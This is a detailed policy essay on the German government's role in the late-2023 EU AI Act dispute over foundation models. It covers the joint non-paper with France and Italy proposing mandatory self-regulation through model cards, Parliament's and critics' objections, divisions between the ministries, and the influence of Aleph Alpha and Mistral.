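# Germany's Federal Economics Ministry in the 2023 AI Act foundation model dispute

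## What was in dispute, and who decided Germany's position?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on it in December 2023. In the last weeks before that agreement, Germany, France and Italy asked that the law place no binding duties on foundation models and rely instead on "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks; GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, is one. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (BMWK, here the Economics Ministry) shared the lead on the AI Act within the German government. Its minister was Robert Habeck, a Green and the Vice-Chancellor. The three governments' joint paper grew out of a meeting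 of their economics ministers.

### A law built around uses

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm that their use can cause. The German government summarised the scheme in *Vorhaben der Bundesregierung bei der Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2022), a written answer to the opposition Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) published by the Bundestag. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk. Systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights may enter the market if they meet mandatory requirements and first pass a conformity assessment. Systems below that level face only transparency duties, and only in certain cases. The draft classed software for selecting job applicants, for example, as high-risk.

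This scheme depends on knowing what a system is for, and a foundation model has no fixed purpose until somebody builds a product on it. In an August 2023 answer to the Left Party (Bundestag, *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung*, 2023), the government said it did not regard foundation models as high-risk systems, because they lacked the concrete purpose that could put them in the high-risk catalogue.

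Regulating only the risky uses of a model, as this might suggest, would place the high-risk duties on a small firm that sells a recruitment tool built on another company's model, even though the firm doesn't know how that company trained or tested it. Even the CDU/CSU, which wanted light rules, accepted documentation duties for the very largest developers so that their customers could meet their own obligations. It did so in a July 2023 motion, the Bundestag's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023).

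The Commission's 2021 draft had no provisions on foundation models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, by Kohn and van Neerven (2023) of the law firm Taylor Wessing, traces how the Council of member states filled the gap under successive presidencies. Slovenia added an Article 52a, which left general-purpose AI as such outside the Act and imposed duties only when it was sold or used for a regulated application. France then proposed certain obligations for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems, and the Czech presidency later proposed applying the full set of high-risk duties to it. The Council fixed its position on 6 December 2022. According to the CDU/CSU, the compromise still kept generative AI largely out of the Act, because the Commission first had to carry out an impact assessment and a consultation. Germany voted in favour but attached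 a statement asking for improvements.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week earlier. Within months, large language models had moved to the top of the G7's agenda, and the European Parliament decided to write rules for them into the Act. The CDU/CSU called ChatGPT a turning point and noted with concern that about 73 per cent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China.

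Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its new Article 28b introduced the term "foundation model" into the text and, as Kohn and van Neerven stress, imposed duties on providers of such models regardless of the models' risk category. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document the model for the firms building on it, and register it in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose what copyrighted material they had used in training.

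The German government had not settled its response to this. In its August answer to the Bundestag, it still pointed to the Council's rules on general-purpose systems as the way to address risks from foundation models, and said its review was continuing. The ministries had not yet agreed among themselves on the copyright disclosure. The government wrote that any requirements for generative AI had to be proportionate and workable along the value chain, and must not deter development in Europe. These conditions allowed for either light binding duties or none.

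### The two-tier proposal and the walkout

The final bargaining on an EU law takes place in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Franziska Brantner, parliamentary state secretary in the Economics Ministry, explained the procedure to the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December 2023 (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung*, 2023). The country that holds the Council presidency, at that time Spain, obtains a mandate from the other governments, negotiates with Parliament's rapporteurs and the Commission, and then checks the result with those governments. Germany therefore did not negotiate in the trilogue directly but influenced it through the mandate, which several large states together could withhold.

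At the trilogue of 24 October 2023, the negotiators seemed close to a two-tier approach, with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Parliament thereby gave up its plan for uniform rules. The Spanish presidency put this approach into a draft on 5 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven, every provider would have to supply technical documentation on the model's performance and limits, and proof that it respected copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The stricter tier would mostly have applied to companies from outside Europe.

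The Council and Parliament had not agreed on how to define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself. The draft had a separate rule for general-purpose AI systems, the products built on such models. A provider that licensed one to a customer for a high-risk use would have to name the possible high-risk uses and give the customer the information it needed to comply.

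France and Germany objected to having tiers at all. Mangin reported in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that they thought the law should focus on the risk posed by AI systems rather than on the underlying models. The resistance came into the open on 9 November, when delegates in the Council's telecommunications working party spoke against any rules for foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven call this a sudden U-turn and attribute it to pressure from national AI companies. "U-turn" is a little strong for Germany, because its government had been so undecided in August, but the objection did come very late.

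The next day, Friday 10 November, the negotiators met for a technical trilogue on foundation models and general-purpose AI. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives left the room together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate. Kohn and van Neerven date the early exit to the working party of 9 November, but Parliament does not sit in that Council body, and DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023) also dates the breakdown of the talks to 10 November. Kai Zenner, adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, later said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

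### Who held the file in Berlin

Germany's coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) had divided responsibility for the Act between ministries since its first day in office. Under the Chancellor's organisational decree of 8 December 2021, the Economics Ministry and the Federal Ministry of Justice jointly led the negotiations. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (the Digital Ministry), under Volker Wissing of the FDP, took part in the coordination between ministries and presented the agreed German position in the Telecommunications Council, the meeting of ministers responsible for the Act. The government described this arrangement in its 2022 answer to the Bundestag, which the Economics Ministry sent on its behalf.

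Outsiders often misidentified the lead ministries. A Reuters report from November 2023, Euronews' *EU AI Act*, named Economics and Digital as the two in charge and left out Justice. The CDU/CSU motion of July 2023 lists all three as lead ministries in one passage but correctly gives the formal lead to Economics and Justice in another.

According to the motion, the arrangement reflected a dispute across all three governing parties, reduced Germany's influence in Brussels and had prevented Wissing from pressing for innovation in the Council. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU repeated the criticism in the digital committee on 13 December. He told Wissing that the members had just questioned the Economics and Justice ministries about the outcome of the trilogue, and that the Digital Ministry and its minister had played no role in it. Brandl liked the position Wissing had taken in the press but did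 not have the impression that it had entered the negotiations.

Wissing called the example "particularly unsuitable". According to the Bundestag minutes, he answered that he and his ministry had played an important part in the AI Act. He said he had represented the government at the G7 and the G20, and had personally proposed that the G7 digital ministers draw up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, intending it to prepare the ground for the Act. He also said the government had spoken with one clear voice in the Telecommunications Council the week before.

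Most of this answer concerns diplomacy outside the EU, where the Digital Ministry was prominent. Wissing had also attended both days of Britain's AI Safety Summit in early November, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). The answer does not show that his ministry steered the talks on the Act. Brantner thanked the Justice Ministry for its excellent cooperation and did not mention Wissing's ministry. But Klaus Meyer-Cabri, the department head who spoke for the Justice Ministry, told the same committee that Wissing had set out, on behalf of the whole government, the standard for judging the result. Brandl's claim of "no role" is therefore too strong.

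### From Rome to the Council presidency

The joint paper began with the economics ministers. On 30 October 2023 Habeck met Bruno Le Maire of France and Adolfo Urso of Italy in Rome, together with industry representatives from the three countries. An AFP report from the same day, published by The Peninsula as *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023), confirms the date. The Rome meeting was the ministers' second in this format, after one on critical raw materials in Berlin in June.

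Italy's embassy in Paris published the joint communiqué on its website as *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*. In it, the ministers welcomed progress towards the Act and called for an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach" with less bureaucracy. They also backed a European consortium to develop language and foundation models. The communiqué does not propose self-regulation or mention a code of conduct, so the three governments must have settled on that approach, at least publicly, in the following three weeks.

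In the December committee meeting, Brandl asked who had written the paper. Brantner first replied that France, Germany and Italy had. Pressed on which ministry it came from, she said that the Rome meeting had prompted a common position, that a joint process within the German government had followed, and that France and Germany had then sent the paper to the Council presidency. Meyer-Cabri said more categorically that it was "the paper of the federal government" and that no single ministry had written it and then cleared it with Paris and Rome. According to Meyer-Cabri, the three countries had submitted it as a basis for the presidency's negotiating mandate.

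This is a credible description of the paper's formal standing, because the coalition's ministries had to agree on positions of this kind, but it doesn't establish who drafted it. The starting point in Rome suggests that the Economics Ministry did. Brantner's remark to Reuters in November, cited by Euronews, that "we have developed a proposal" to balance the opportunities and the risks is slight further evidence. In *Berlin, Paris und Rom einig über KI-Regulierung in der EU*, a notice on her own website, Brantner called the deal an important step for the coalition as well, which suggests that agreement inside the government had taken some work.

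The committee minutes do not record when the paper was sent. Reuters had seen it by the weekend of 18 and 19 November. The paper, addressed to the Spanish presidency, became public on Monday 20 November, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Digital summit government wants sensible AI regulation*. Spain replied the same day that it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement, according to another Table.Media report, *AI Act* (2023).

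### Habeck and Wissing

Although Habeck was a Green and Wissing a Free Democrat, the two ministers' public statements show hardly any disagreement over how far to regulate foundation models. In Rome on 30 October, Habeck said that he was "closely aligned" with his French and Italian colleagues on the need for innovation-friendly regulation, "including general purpose AI", and that the Act should set rules where specific risks arise in application. Wissing told Reuters in November that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" if Europe wanted to be among the leaders.

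On 20 and 21 November their ministries held the government's digital summit in Jena (BMWK, 2023). In a podcast published as the summit opened, Habeck called for "a sensible AI regulation at European level" and warned that one could get a lot wrong. Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing warns Europe against too much AI regulation* reported that Wissing told the audience in Jena that Europe must not signal that it wants to be the most strictly regulated market, because the technology would then move elsewhere. Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI* reported that both ministers firmly opposed restrictions on the underlying technology, while civil society representatives at the summit called for strict rules.

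They differed more in what they hoped to gain. Habeck argued that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home and applying it across the economy. Wissing told the digital committee on 13 December that nobody could foresee the reach of rules on the technology itself, and that AI was moving so fast that such rules might soon be outdated. He also put more weight on international coordination. He thought the G7 code was the right approach because it gave companies everywhere the same conditions and because countries could control the security risks of AI only globally. But he told the industry association Bitkom on 1 December that he opposed a race to deregulate as much as a race to regulate, according to Bitkom's *Digitalminister Wissing* (2023).

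The joint paper proposes a code of conduct for model developers alongside a law on applications, a combination that looks much like Wissing's programme. This doesn't prove that his ministry drafted the paper, but it makes it hard to attribute the paper to Habeck alone.

Wissing also seems to have been readier than Habeck to see the Act fail. Barbara Benkstein of the far-right AfD told the committee that before the final trilogue he had called a possible failure "less dramatic" and said that what mattered was getting the Act right. The quotation comes from her account. Brantner did not dispute it and agreed with him, saying that negotiations had to continue until they produced something good rather than end in a bad deal. No comparable remark by Habeck is on record from these weeks. After the December agreement, Brantner and Wissing spoke in the same committee about an hour apart. Brantner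 gave a provisional but favourable verdict, while Wissing declined to judge the result until he had the text and promised to engage with it constructively "but also not uncritically".

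## What did the joint paper propose, and what were the objections?

Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* on Saturday 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The two-page document is a non-paper, a position paper with no formal status in the negotiation. About half of it concerns foundation models.

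### Applications, systems and models

The governments supported the Act as a whole but wanted it to regulate the application of AI "and not the technology as such". They wrote that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They therefore asked for the Act to distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems, and thought that rules for the systems fitted its risk-based approach better. As an example, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the Act would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4.

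For the models themselves, the governments opposed "un-tested norms" and wanted to rely "in the meantime" on mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. This wording left room for binding rules later. The codes could draw on the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced the code that Wissing promoted. They could also follow Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged companies to apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily to systems that were not high-risk, but neither the G7 code nor the Article 69 codes were binding. The governments rejected the two-tier approach in one sentence, without giving a reason.

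### How self-regulation would have worked

The mandatory part of the scheme was the model card, a document that developers would have to write and make available for each foundation model. It would have to explain how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are, and to address "some level of transparency and security". The governments left the details to best practice among developers. Their examples were the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The examples did not include the training data.

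An AI governance body "could" help develop guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make any suspected violation public.

The joint paper proposed no sanctions at first. A sanction system "could then be set up" after an observation period if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the breaches. An analysis of the failures and an impact assessment would have to come first. A developer that published an accurate model card for a badly secured model would not meet this condition, because it covers only transparency.

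Suppose a fictional company, Lindwald, releases a language model. Its model card gives the parameter count, the intended uses and a bias study, but leaves out the results of security tests. A small firm that wants to build a hospital triage tool on the model asks for them, and Lindwald refuses. It isn't clear that Lindwald has broken any rule, because it has published a card and the governments mentioned red-teaming only as an example of what a card could include.

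If the governance body's guidelines call for the tests, the small firm can report the omission and the body can publish it as a suspected violation. Lindwald may then correct the card to keep its customers, but the paper gives the body no power to fine it, order a correction or take the model off the market. If Lindwald does nothing, the breach becomes evidence for the observation period. Officials would then have to find repeated breaches, analyse them, complete an impact assessment and set up sanctions, which would presumably take new legislation. Until then, perhaps years after the triage tool had gone on sale, nobody could compel Lindwald to correct the card, and publicity would be the only pressure on it. A corrected card would also rest on Lindwald's word, since the paper does not provide for the body to test models itself.

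A Reuters report published by Euronews described the commitments as voluntary but binding on providers that signed up to them. That may be a fair description of the codes, but the joint paper requires a model card for every foundation model.

### The reasons given

The governments' main concern was that early rules would hold back European developers. They wrote of "unnecessary administrative burdens" and of letting European companies emerge in a global race. A spokesperson for Germany's representation in Brussels said in TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* that regulating the models "too much too early would hinder and inhibit innovation". The point about timing has some force, because Parliament's rules for foundation models were only five months old and nobody had tried them in practice.

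The argument about cost is weaker, at least for the largest models. At Science Media Center Germany's press briefing *AI Act – aktueller Stand und Ausblick* on 7 December 2023, the law professor Philipp Hacker cited an estimate by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, that complying with rules like Parliament's would account for about 1 per cent of the roughly €60 million cost of developing a top model, or about €600,000. Hacker concluded that Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford it too. But the estimate concerns very expensive models, and the same testing and paperwork would take a larger share of a cheaper model's budget.

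Reuters reported another reason, which does not appear in the circulated text. If the rules at first bound only large providers, most of them American, customers might trust smaller European providers less and go elsewhere, despite those providers' apparent advantage. The three governments therefore wanted the same rules for everyone. Reuters attributed the narrower scope to Parliament's June position, but that position covered all providers of foundation models. The worry applies better to the later two-tier approach, although that also included basic duties for every provider.

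Fourteen AI specialists, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argued against the three governments in *Le Monde* on 27 November, in an article titled *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023). They argued that if customers value rules, they should also value rules that someone enforces. Complying with a European law on foundation models would therefore work as a label of trust, they wrote, and give Europe's new developers a competitive advantage at home and abroad.

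Germany soon tried to make the scheme more specific. On 26 November, Table.Media's *Wissing* (2023) reported that Germany wanted to bring a new paper into the negotiations on the "regulated self-regulation" of foundation models, and that Wissing wanted standards bodies to regulate the models. The joint paper had already suggested giving such bodies further mandates, because standards could adapt to future developments. EU product law often works this way, with legislators setting general requirements and standards bodies filling in the technical detail.

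A standard could have settled whether Lindwald's card was complete, but Lindwald would have been obliged to complete it only if the Act also made the underlying requirement binding. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford who spoke alongside Hacker, also objected to relying on standards. She said that industry wrote most of the standards for the Act and that the two civil society organisations involved were observers without a vote.

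### Parliament's refusal

"This is a declaration of war," an unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv (*France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). A meeting of Parliament's shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for the political groups, did not go ahead as planned on 20 November, according to Table.Media. Some of the resistance predated the paper. On 14 November, the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak told TIME that the Council seemed to want almost no requirements for smaller models and perhaps transparency for bigger ones, which she called "an absolute no go".

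Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat, rejected the proposal in a post that Meyer quotes. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, and that Parliament was asking for exactly these in the Act. The governments also wanted the codes to secure transparency, the flow of information to other companies and protection against abuse, but they disagreed with Voss on whether to make these requirements binding at once.

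Brando Benifei, the Italian Social Democrat who was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, objected that the proposal contained "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules" and called for clear obligations backed by sanctions (Briganti, 2023, *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*). As evidence that the governance of companies with powerful models could be unstable, he pointed to OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, only for him to return within days. The episode is relevant to a scheme that relies on a company keeping its own promises, though it does not show that OpenAI's models were unsafe. The governments could reply that they had provided for sanctions if self-regulation failed. Benifei wanted sanctions in place from the start, though he was willing to limit how many models the rules covered.

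On 19 November the Commission presented a new two-tier compromise in which the most powerful models would face only an additional, non-binding code of conduct. Two days later, officials told TIME that they expected the talks to centre on this proposal. Parliament's negotiators responded with a discussion paper, which Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso quote in Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023). The negotiators wrote that an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems". They wanted technical transparency for all general-purpose models, and binding duties on documentation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental standards for those with systemic risk. As a concession to innovation, they exempted basic research, development and prototypes not yet on the market.

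By 27 November Parliament was prepared to accept a code of conduct if binding duties accompanied it. According to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament's negotiators were considering letting a future AI Office examine a developer's documentation and evaluate the model itself, a power the joint paper did not include. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, and the meeting ended without progress.

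### Critics outside Parliament

On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that if the Act did not cover foundation models, its weakening or failure would count as "a historic failure". Jascha Bareis, who quotes the letter in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. That is a fair question about the scheme's first phase, but Bareis's claim that there would be no external check at all overlooks the governance body and the publication of suspected violations.

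Keller and Warso called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron, but the phrase is coherent, because a law can require a company to publish a document and let the industry decide much of its content. The practical difficulty is deciding what happens when the company doesn't comply.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, gave the most detailed reply. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* recalled that the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code of practice on disinformation. Hacker used the same example. The example applies fully to a voluntary code, but a developer could not opt out of the model card in the same way, although at first it would pay no penalty for failing to publish one.

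The institute also objected that Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and that much of the industry already used them. The governments saw this as an advantage because they wanted to build on tested practice, and a general duty would at least reach developers that published nothing. The institute's stronger objection was that developers assess themselves in these cards and that recording a bias does not remove it. It wanted independent experts to test the models.

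The philosopher Luciano Floridi and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, president of the AI4People institute, wrote to Macron, Meloni and Scholz in a letter dated 26 November. According to Euronews (2023), they argued that companies left to regulate themselves might put profit before safety. AI4People introduced the letter in *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). It called self-regulation "NON-regulation".

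In Germany, Daniel Privitera, head of the AI risk centre KIRA, told Table.Media that letting American developers write their own rules would harm Europe. He wanted strict rules only for the strongest models, the kind of tier the three governments had ruled out. The German data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation, Table.Media reported on 30 November. Netzwerk Autorenrechte (2023), a network of 15 authors' and translators' organisations, appealed to Scholz, Habeck and Wissing on 21 November. It accused the governments of abandoning a consensus among member states on transparency and liability for developers of generative AI. The matter was less settled than "consensus" suggests, at least in Berlin, where the ministries were still reviewing their position in August.

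Amnesty International focused on the danger to the Act as a whole. Its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three countries to stop delaying the negotiations and called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy". Her examples were mass surveillance, policing, welfare decisions and border control, all uses of AI that the Act could still have regulated under the governments' approach. Her statement is therefore a better argument for passing the law than for rules on models.

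### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

The governments had a good case about many harms. The same language model can suggest recipes or rank job applicants, and only the second use affects someone's livelihood. Some people compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, whose design cannot prevent a user from hurting someone.

The Future of Life Institute answered that a foundation model is itself a product, since companies such as OpenAI charge for access to it, and that choices made in training affect every application. Biased training data, for example, will increase discriminatory outputs whatever the makers of later products do. Wachter compared regulating only applications to fitting a water filter in every household instead of cleaning a spring contaminated with lead. She favoured regulating both foundation models and applications.

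Misuse is a harder case for the governments. Hacker worried that people could use foundation models to write malware or prepare attacks with biological or chemical weapons. If a criminal downloads a model and runs it privately, no company is in a position to prevent the harm. The governments could reply that their approach let the Act regulate general-purpose AI systems, including chatbots, so a chatbot's provider would still have duties. That reply does not address the downloaded model or harm done before anyone uses a model. According to TIME, the AI Now Institute raised one such earlier harm, privacy violations in collecting training data.

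Some of the critics' arguments went too far. Wachter said that a model with too many uses for anyone to foresee the risks is by definition a high-risk technology, but the same reasoning would make an ordinary computer high-risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* added that there might soon be a danger of losing control of models. Such a danger would be a strong reason to regulate developers directly, because it could arise without a customer's application, but the centre did not explain how it would arise.

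Still, the governments' scheme is hard to reconcile with the view that risk arises only in use. They wanted model cards to report bias studies and red-teaming, and codes of conduct to protect "the security of the foundation models against abuse". A developer can examine all of this before a customer has built anything. The governments thus accepted that models need checking, and they disagreed with Parliament mainly over whether the law should require more than a model card.

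### Could downstream firms meet their duties?

Under the governments' approach, the maker of a high-risk product would face binding duties from the start, while the developer of the underlying model would face no sanctions. Bengio and colleagues argued that European manufacturers could be held solely responsible for the unreliability of models they had not built. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, had told TIME earlier in 2023 that it is developers who make the important choices about how these models work.

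The three governments' answer was model cards, which they wrote would secure the "flow of information in the value chain". These might be enough for some duties. The firm with the triage tool can test the tool on its own patients' data, write instructions for doctors and arrange human supervision without Lindwald's help. But it cannot reconstruct what data Lindwald trained the model on or which attacks Lindwald tested. The governments' examples of card contents left out the training data and gave the firm no right to demand information about the attacks. A large customer might obtain both through a contract, but a small one would have less bargaining power.

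The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 AI companies, agreed with much of the joint paper. It wanted the Act to focus on applications and opposed tiers for models. Yet it warned on 30 November that without sufficient documentation, firms using foundation models for high-risk purposes would face "a liability risk that they cannot adequately manage". It said these firms might use the technology less, or buy only from developers rich enough to cover their customers' legal risks, which would strengthen the largest companies. The association therefore supported a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for model developers. DIHK, the national federation of chambers of commerce, similarly insisted in a paper that the G7 code must not replace transparency requirements for foundation models.

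Bareis claimed that the proposal moved "all" compliance and liability costs to the firms and public bodies that use the models. That is an exaggeration, because developers would still have had to produce the cards. But the narrower objection is valid, because product makers would have had enforceable duties without an enforceable way to get the information they needed. Two years later, in interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), firms working with high-risk systems still reported difficulty getting the information they needed for compliance, particularly when they used open-source models.

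## How far did Aleph Alpha and Mistral shape the German position?

Germany and France each had a start-up in 2023 that politicians could present as a European answer to OpenAI. Jonas Andrulis, who had worked at Apple, founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019 to make Europe independent in AI, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*. It sold language models under the name Luminous. By May 2023 it had raised €28 million, and late that year it announced a funding round of about $500 million.

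Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google's DeepMind, set up Mistral in April 2023 with co-founders from American technology companies. *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Mistral raised €105 million within four weeks. The company had about 20 employees during the dispute. One of its co-founders was Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022.

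### What the companies wanted

In his written evidence for a Bundestag hearing on 24 May 2023 (*Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*), Andrulis objected to most of the duties in Parliament's draft Article 28b. He asked how a small or medium-sized company could prove that it had reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would need experts in all these fields, he wrote, at an unpredictable cost. He had similar doubts about the duties to supply extensive technical documentation, publish a summary of copyrighted training data and have independent experts evaluate the model. He argued that rich companies from outside Europe were calling for strict regulation because they could afford large legal teams and start-ups could not. He added that customers were already raising the future rules in contract negotiations.

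He accepted some duties. He wrote that companies using generative AI for high-risk purposes need transparency about the provider's methods and some control over the environment the model runs in, so that they can meet their responsibilities. He added that customers could hardly use essential functions responsibly if they could not run them reliably on their own infrastructure. A rule along those lines would have been awkward for competitors that offered their models only through their own cloud services.

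According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Aleph Alpha insisted in lobby papers that the law should regulate only the application of models, not the models themselves. LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for transparency in lobbying, obtained the papers. Aleph Alpha's position is close to the joint paper's wording.

On Mistral's side, O did most of the public arguing. He wrote in 2023 that the planned rules for foundation models would be "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models. He also initiated an open letter with Airbus chairman René Obermann and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks.

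O defended this position under oath in May 2026, before a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026). He said he would accept very strong duties for risky applications, or for companies with so many users that they shape the market. But he saw no sense in regulating a model because of the computing power used to train it, regardless of whether it was used to study clouds or recommend cat videos. He thought such a rule was no problem for Mistral, which had raised a lot of money, but would burden small new companies.

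His account of how the rules came about is less reliable. Parliament pressed for duties for foundation models and adopted them in June 2023, but he said the provisions he opposed dated from September and came from a Commission alarmed by a letter from Elon Musk.

Campaigners accuse O of changing sides because in 2022, as a minister, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". O told the inquiry that his positions had not changed at all. The two statements are compatible, since he called for more regulation before Parliament had drafted any rules for foundation models, and he still supports strict rules for AI products aimed at children.

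Both chief executives were content with the result. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Mensch as telling *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis as praising "significant improvements on the finish line". Their satisfaction does not show that their companies shaped the German position, because the outcome would have suited them whoever had brought it about.

### Access to ministers

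Aleph Alpha had remarkable access to the government for a company of its size. Between June and November 2023, it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Scholz, Habeck and Wissing, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which drew on LobbyControl's research. In August, Andrulis met the entire government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg, north of Berlin.

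Corporate Europe Observatory does not break the 12 meetings down by ministry or subject, and some may have had little to do with the AI Act. Aleph Alpha also wanted the state as a customer. In evidence to the Bundestag, Andrulis had asked for simpler procedures for companies and public authorities to work together, and described "European AI" as a possible precondition for digital government.

Aleph Alpha spent very little on lobbying. Its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2025), lists spending of €30,001 to €40,000 for 2023 and the equivalent of 0.35 full-time posts. The company first registered on 17 August 2023, in the middle of the period that LobbyControl examined. LobbyControl's *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024) puts Microsoft's annual spending on EU lobbying at €7 million or more. The figures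 come from different registers, and Aleph Alpha's covers only contacts with the Bundestag and the federal government, but that does not explain so wide a gap.

A small lobbying budget does not rule out large influence, because a promising German company needs little money or time to meet a minister who wants to meet its founder. The register measures lobbying effort, and Aleph Alpha seems to have needed little of it.

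Mistral's known contacts were in Paris and Brussels. It opened a Brussels lobbying office in the summer of 2023 with O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe. Its representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, little more than two months after the company was founded. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner, and Dust's founder was later amazed that the state had announced something he had proposed within a week. O and Mensch also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, as did representatives of Google and Meta. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues.

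None of this is evidence of lobbying in Berlin. If Mistral influenced the German position, it probably did so through the French government. An unnamed source close to the trilogue told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that Germany was increasingly supporting the French position.

Winning over Berlin and Paris mattered a great deal. Katzemich and colleagues point out that four member states with at least 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a decision in the Council. Germany, France and Italy together were well above that share and needed only one more government to form a blocking minority.

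### What the ministry already feared

The Economics Ministry was worried about American dominance before any of the 12 meetings took place. On 18 April 2023 its officials wrote a briefing for a video conference at which Brantner and a state secretary were to talk to company executives about large AI models. The file, BMWK's *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), became public under information law. The officials wrote that 73 per cent of large models were American and 15 per cent Chinese, figures the CDU/CSU would repeat in its July motion. They warned that Germany could become dependent on American models, which would force its companies to share sensitive data and make it hard for them to change supplier. For the closing remarks, they suggested saying that Germany still had a "window of opportunity" to catch up, but that it would close.

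The officials mentioned the AI Act only in passing, as one of the areas in which a country without its own models would have less influence, and did not discuss whether the law should regulate foundation models. They proposed investment, mainly by companies. They doubted that the federal budget had money for it and advised the ministry's leaders not to raise state funding unless asked. The ministry wanted German models but could not promise to pay for them, so it had an obvious reason to favour light regulation, though nobody drew that conclusion in the briefing.

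Industry had already helped form this view. The percentages came from LEAM, a feasibility study for large European AI models that the German AI Association produced with funding from the ministry. The association was to open the video conference with a short talk. In a memo five days earlier, BMWK's *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), officials proposed inviting executives from ten large companies active in the AI working group of the industry federation BDI, along with start-ups such as Merantix Momentum, Lengoo and Aleph Alpha. According to the lobby register, Aleph Alpha is also a member of the AI association.

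The digital committee quickly took up the study's figures, using them in a question to Andrulis in May, two months before the CDU/CSU did. By the time Aleph Alpha began meeting ministers, its case for European models was familiar in Berlin and had support well beyond the governing coalition.

### American companies and the associations

Aleph Alpha did not originate the argument that the law should regulate applications and not the technology itself. Microsoft made this argument to the Commission in March 2023, according to minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, and OpenAI had done so shortly before it released ChatGPT.

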